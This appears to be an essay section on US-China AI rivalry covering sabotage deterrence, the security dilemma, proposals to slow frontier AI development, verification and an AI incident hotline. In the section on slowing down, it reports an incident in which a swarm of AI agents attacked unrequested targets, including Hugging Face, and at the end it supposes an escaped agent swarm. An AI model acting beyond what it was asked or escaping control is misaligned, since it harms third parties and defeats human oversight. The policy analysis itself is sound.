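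*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if an AI project threatened to give one state dominance, rivals would have reason to stop it before it finished. They could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on the training run, then attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Large AI projects need big, visible sites that are hard to defend. Since each government knows that the others could wreck its project, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and all have a reason to hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, the paper recommends telling rivals in advance which actions would bring which response, and building data centres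 far from cities.

A serious weakness of this kind of deterrence is that a government must know when its rival is close to the threshold, which is harder to recognise than a missile launch. METR studied Anthropic's data for 11 weeks with the company's cooperation, and its estimates of the acceleration still ranged from almost nothing to nearly threefold. A foreign intelligence service would know much less. Its government might attack a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one because the developer looked no different from the month before.

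The analogy with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate if attacked. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues requires a government to threaten a first strike in peacetime, in response to research and possibly on the soil of a nuclear power. The rival may not believe such a threat, and carrying it out could start the war the doctrine is supposed to prevent. Iran's drones hit three Amazon data centres in 2026, but those sites were in the Gulf and the two sides were already at war.

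The threat is also greater for China, which would lose a larger share of its capacity with each large site it lost. The United States has more of these sites and could move work between them. Both countries would have an incentive to hide and disperse their projects, which would make the projects harder to monitor and give the other side a reason to strike early.

Defenders of the theory can reply that sabotage does not have to be certain to deter. A laboratory's government might hesitate at even a modest chance of losing $35 billion of hardware. That reply is convincing for an open attempt at dominance, such as a huge national project with an announced goal. It is weaker for companies that improve their models a little every week, because no single step would seem to justify an attack.

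### The security dilemma

Each side's defensive measures can also provoke the other. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which a state arms itself to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and does the same, and both end up worse off. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, since a model that finds software flaws can help to repair them or to exploit them. Export controls are also ambiguous. Washington presents them as protection against a stronger Chinese army, while Beijing describes them as an attempt to hold back its economy.

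Some critics believe that talk of a race helps to create one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the assumption that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence wins, and says this assumption is partly behind American export controls. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Anthropic wants, and why anyone should assume that Washington would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it.

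Beliefs about a rival's lead have driven an arms race before. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had at most 25 intercontinental missile launchers, fewer than the United States. Washington continued its build-up anyway, and Moscow spent the rest of the decade catching up.

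The critics are right that a false belief can start a race, but rhetoric is not the only cause of the rivalry. China set up its chip fund in 2014 and published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, well before Washington restricted AI chips. The danger may be greatest if Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI widely than about reaching general intelligence first. American predictions of a decisive lead could then persuade Beijing to race for general intelligence when it had not planned to.

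### Could the United States slow down?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), citing the speed of recent progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with employee-level access would confirm that they had. Companies in democracies would then agree on common limits, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with countries such as China.

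In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Amodei still wants to keep the export controls, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A pause that preserved companies' positions in that race would benefit Anthropic.

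Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind, even if China does not slow down. If research speed depends on the square root of compute, an American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival could match the rival's pace using 29 per cent of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Going slower might also avoid setbacks such as the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026.

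Parrack adds that the United States would keep its advantage in the number of AI workers it could run. Suppose it has nine times China's compute, and China devotes half of its own to research. If the United States spends the same amount on research, the ratio of what remains is:

(9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17

With a sixfold advantage in compute, the low end of the range for national totals, the answer would be 11. Both numbers depend on American research using no more compute in total than China's. It would use more if several American laboratories each matched the Chinese effort.

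Copying is the weak point in this argument. If American laboratories slowed to China's pace while China kept closing 20 per cent of the gap each month, a six-month lead would halve in a little over four months, even with AI speeding up American research. Parrack therefore wants to use part of the time gained to improve security. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. That is plausible while China is behind. To overtake the United States, China would need to do its own research, and it has fewer chips to do it with.

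Others reject a unilateral slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump's insistence on winning. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), the historian Hal Brands accepts that America can slow down, but only if it seriously seeks similar restraint from China.

Under the growth model, the United States could probably slow AI development modestly and temporarily without losing too much of its lead, if laboratories first made their models much harder to steal or distil. A long slowdown would require China to hold back too, because the American advantage in compute may shrink by 2030 and the US government could not be sure of noticing a Chinese breakthrough in time.

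### What Beijing might agree to

A mutual limit would have to be verifiable, and chips are easier to inspect than research. Satellites can show that a large data centre is running, but not whether the machines inside are training a frontier model or answering customers. Inspectors would need access to the laboratories, and even Anthropic, which had invited METR in, did not give it unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other's inspectors more than that soon. IFP recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to draw up guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to prepare verification methods before they need them.

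China's official position allows talks about safety but not accepting second place. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for international cooperation on risks, asserts every country's equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. Beijing regards American chip controls as that kind of obstruction. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

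Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not sign a deal that makes it permanently second, so Washington can get a mutual deal only if it is ready to threaten to throttle China. A large lead gives Washington more to threaten with, but it also makes a freeze at present levels less acceptable to Beijing. A limit that let China catch up to an agreed ceiling might be more acceptable to Beijing but much less acceptable to Washington.

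The two governments have agreed on narrower matters. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi in September 2026. The White House then announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Two months later the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips, days before Trump left to meet Xi again in Shenzhen.

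A hotline between the United States and China could stop one government from mistaking an escaped swarm of AI agents for an attack, and it wouldn't require either country to slow down or accept the other's lead. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.
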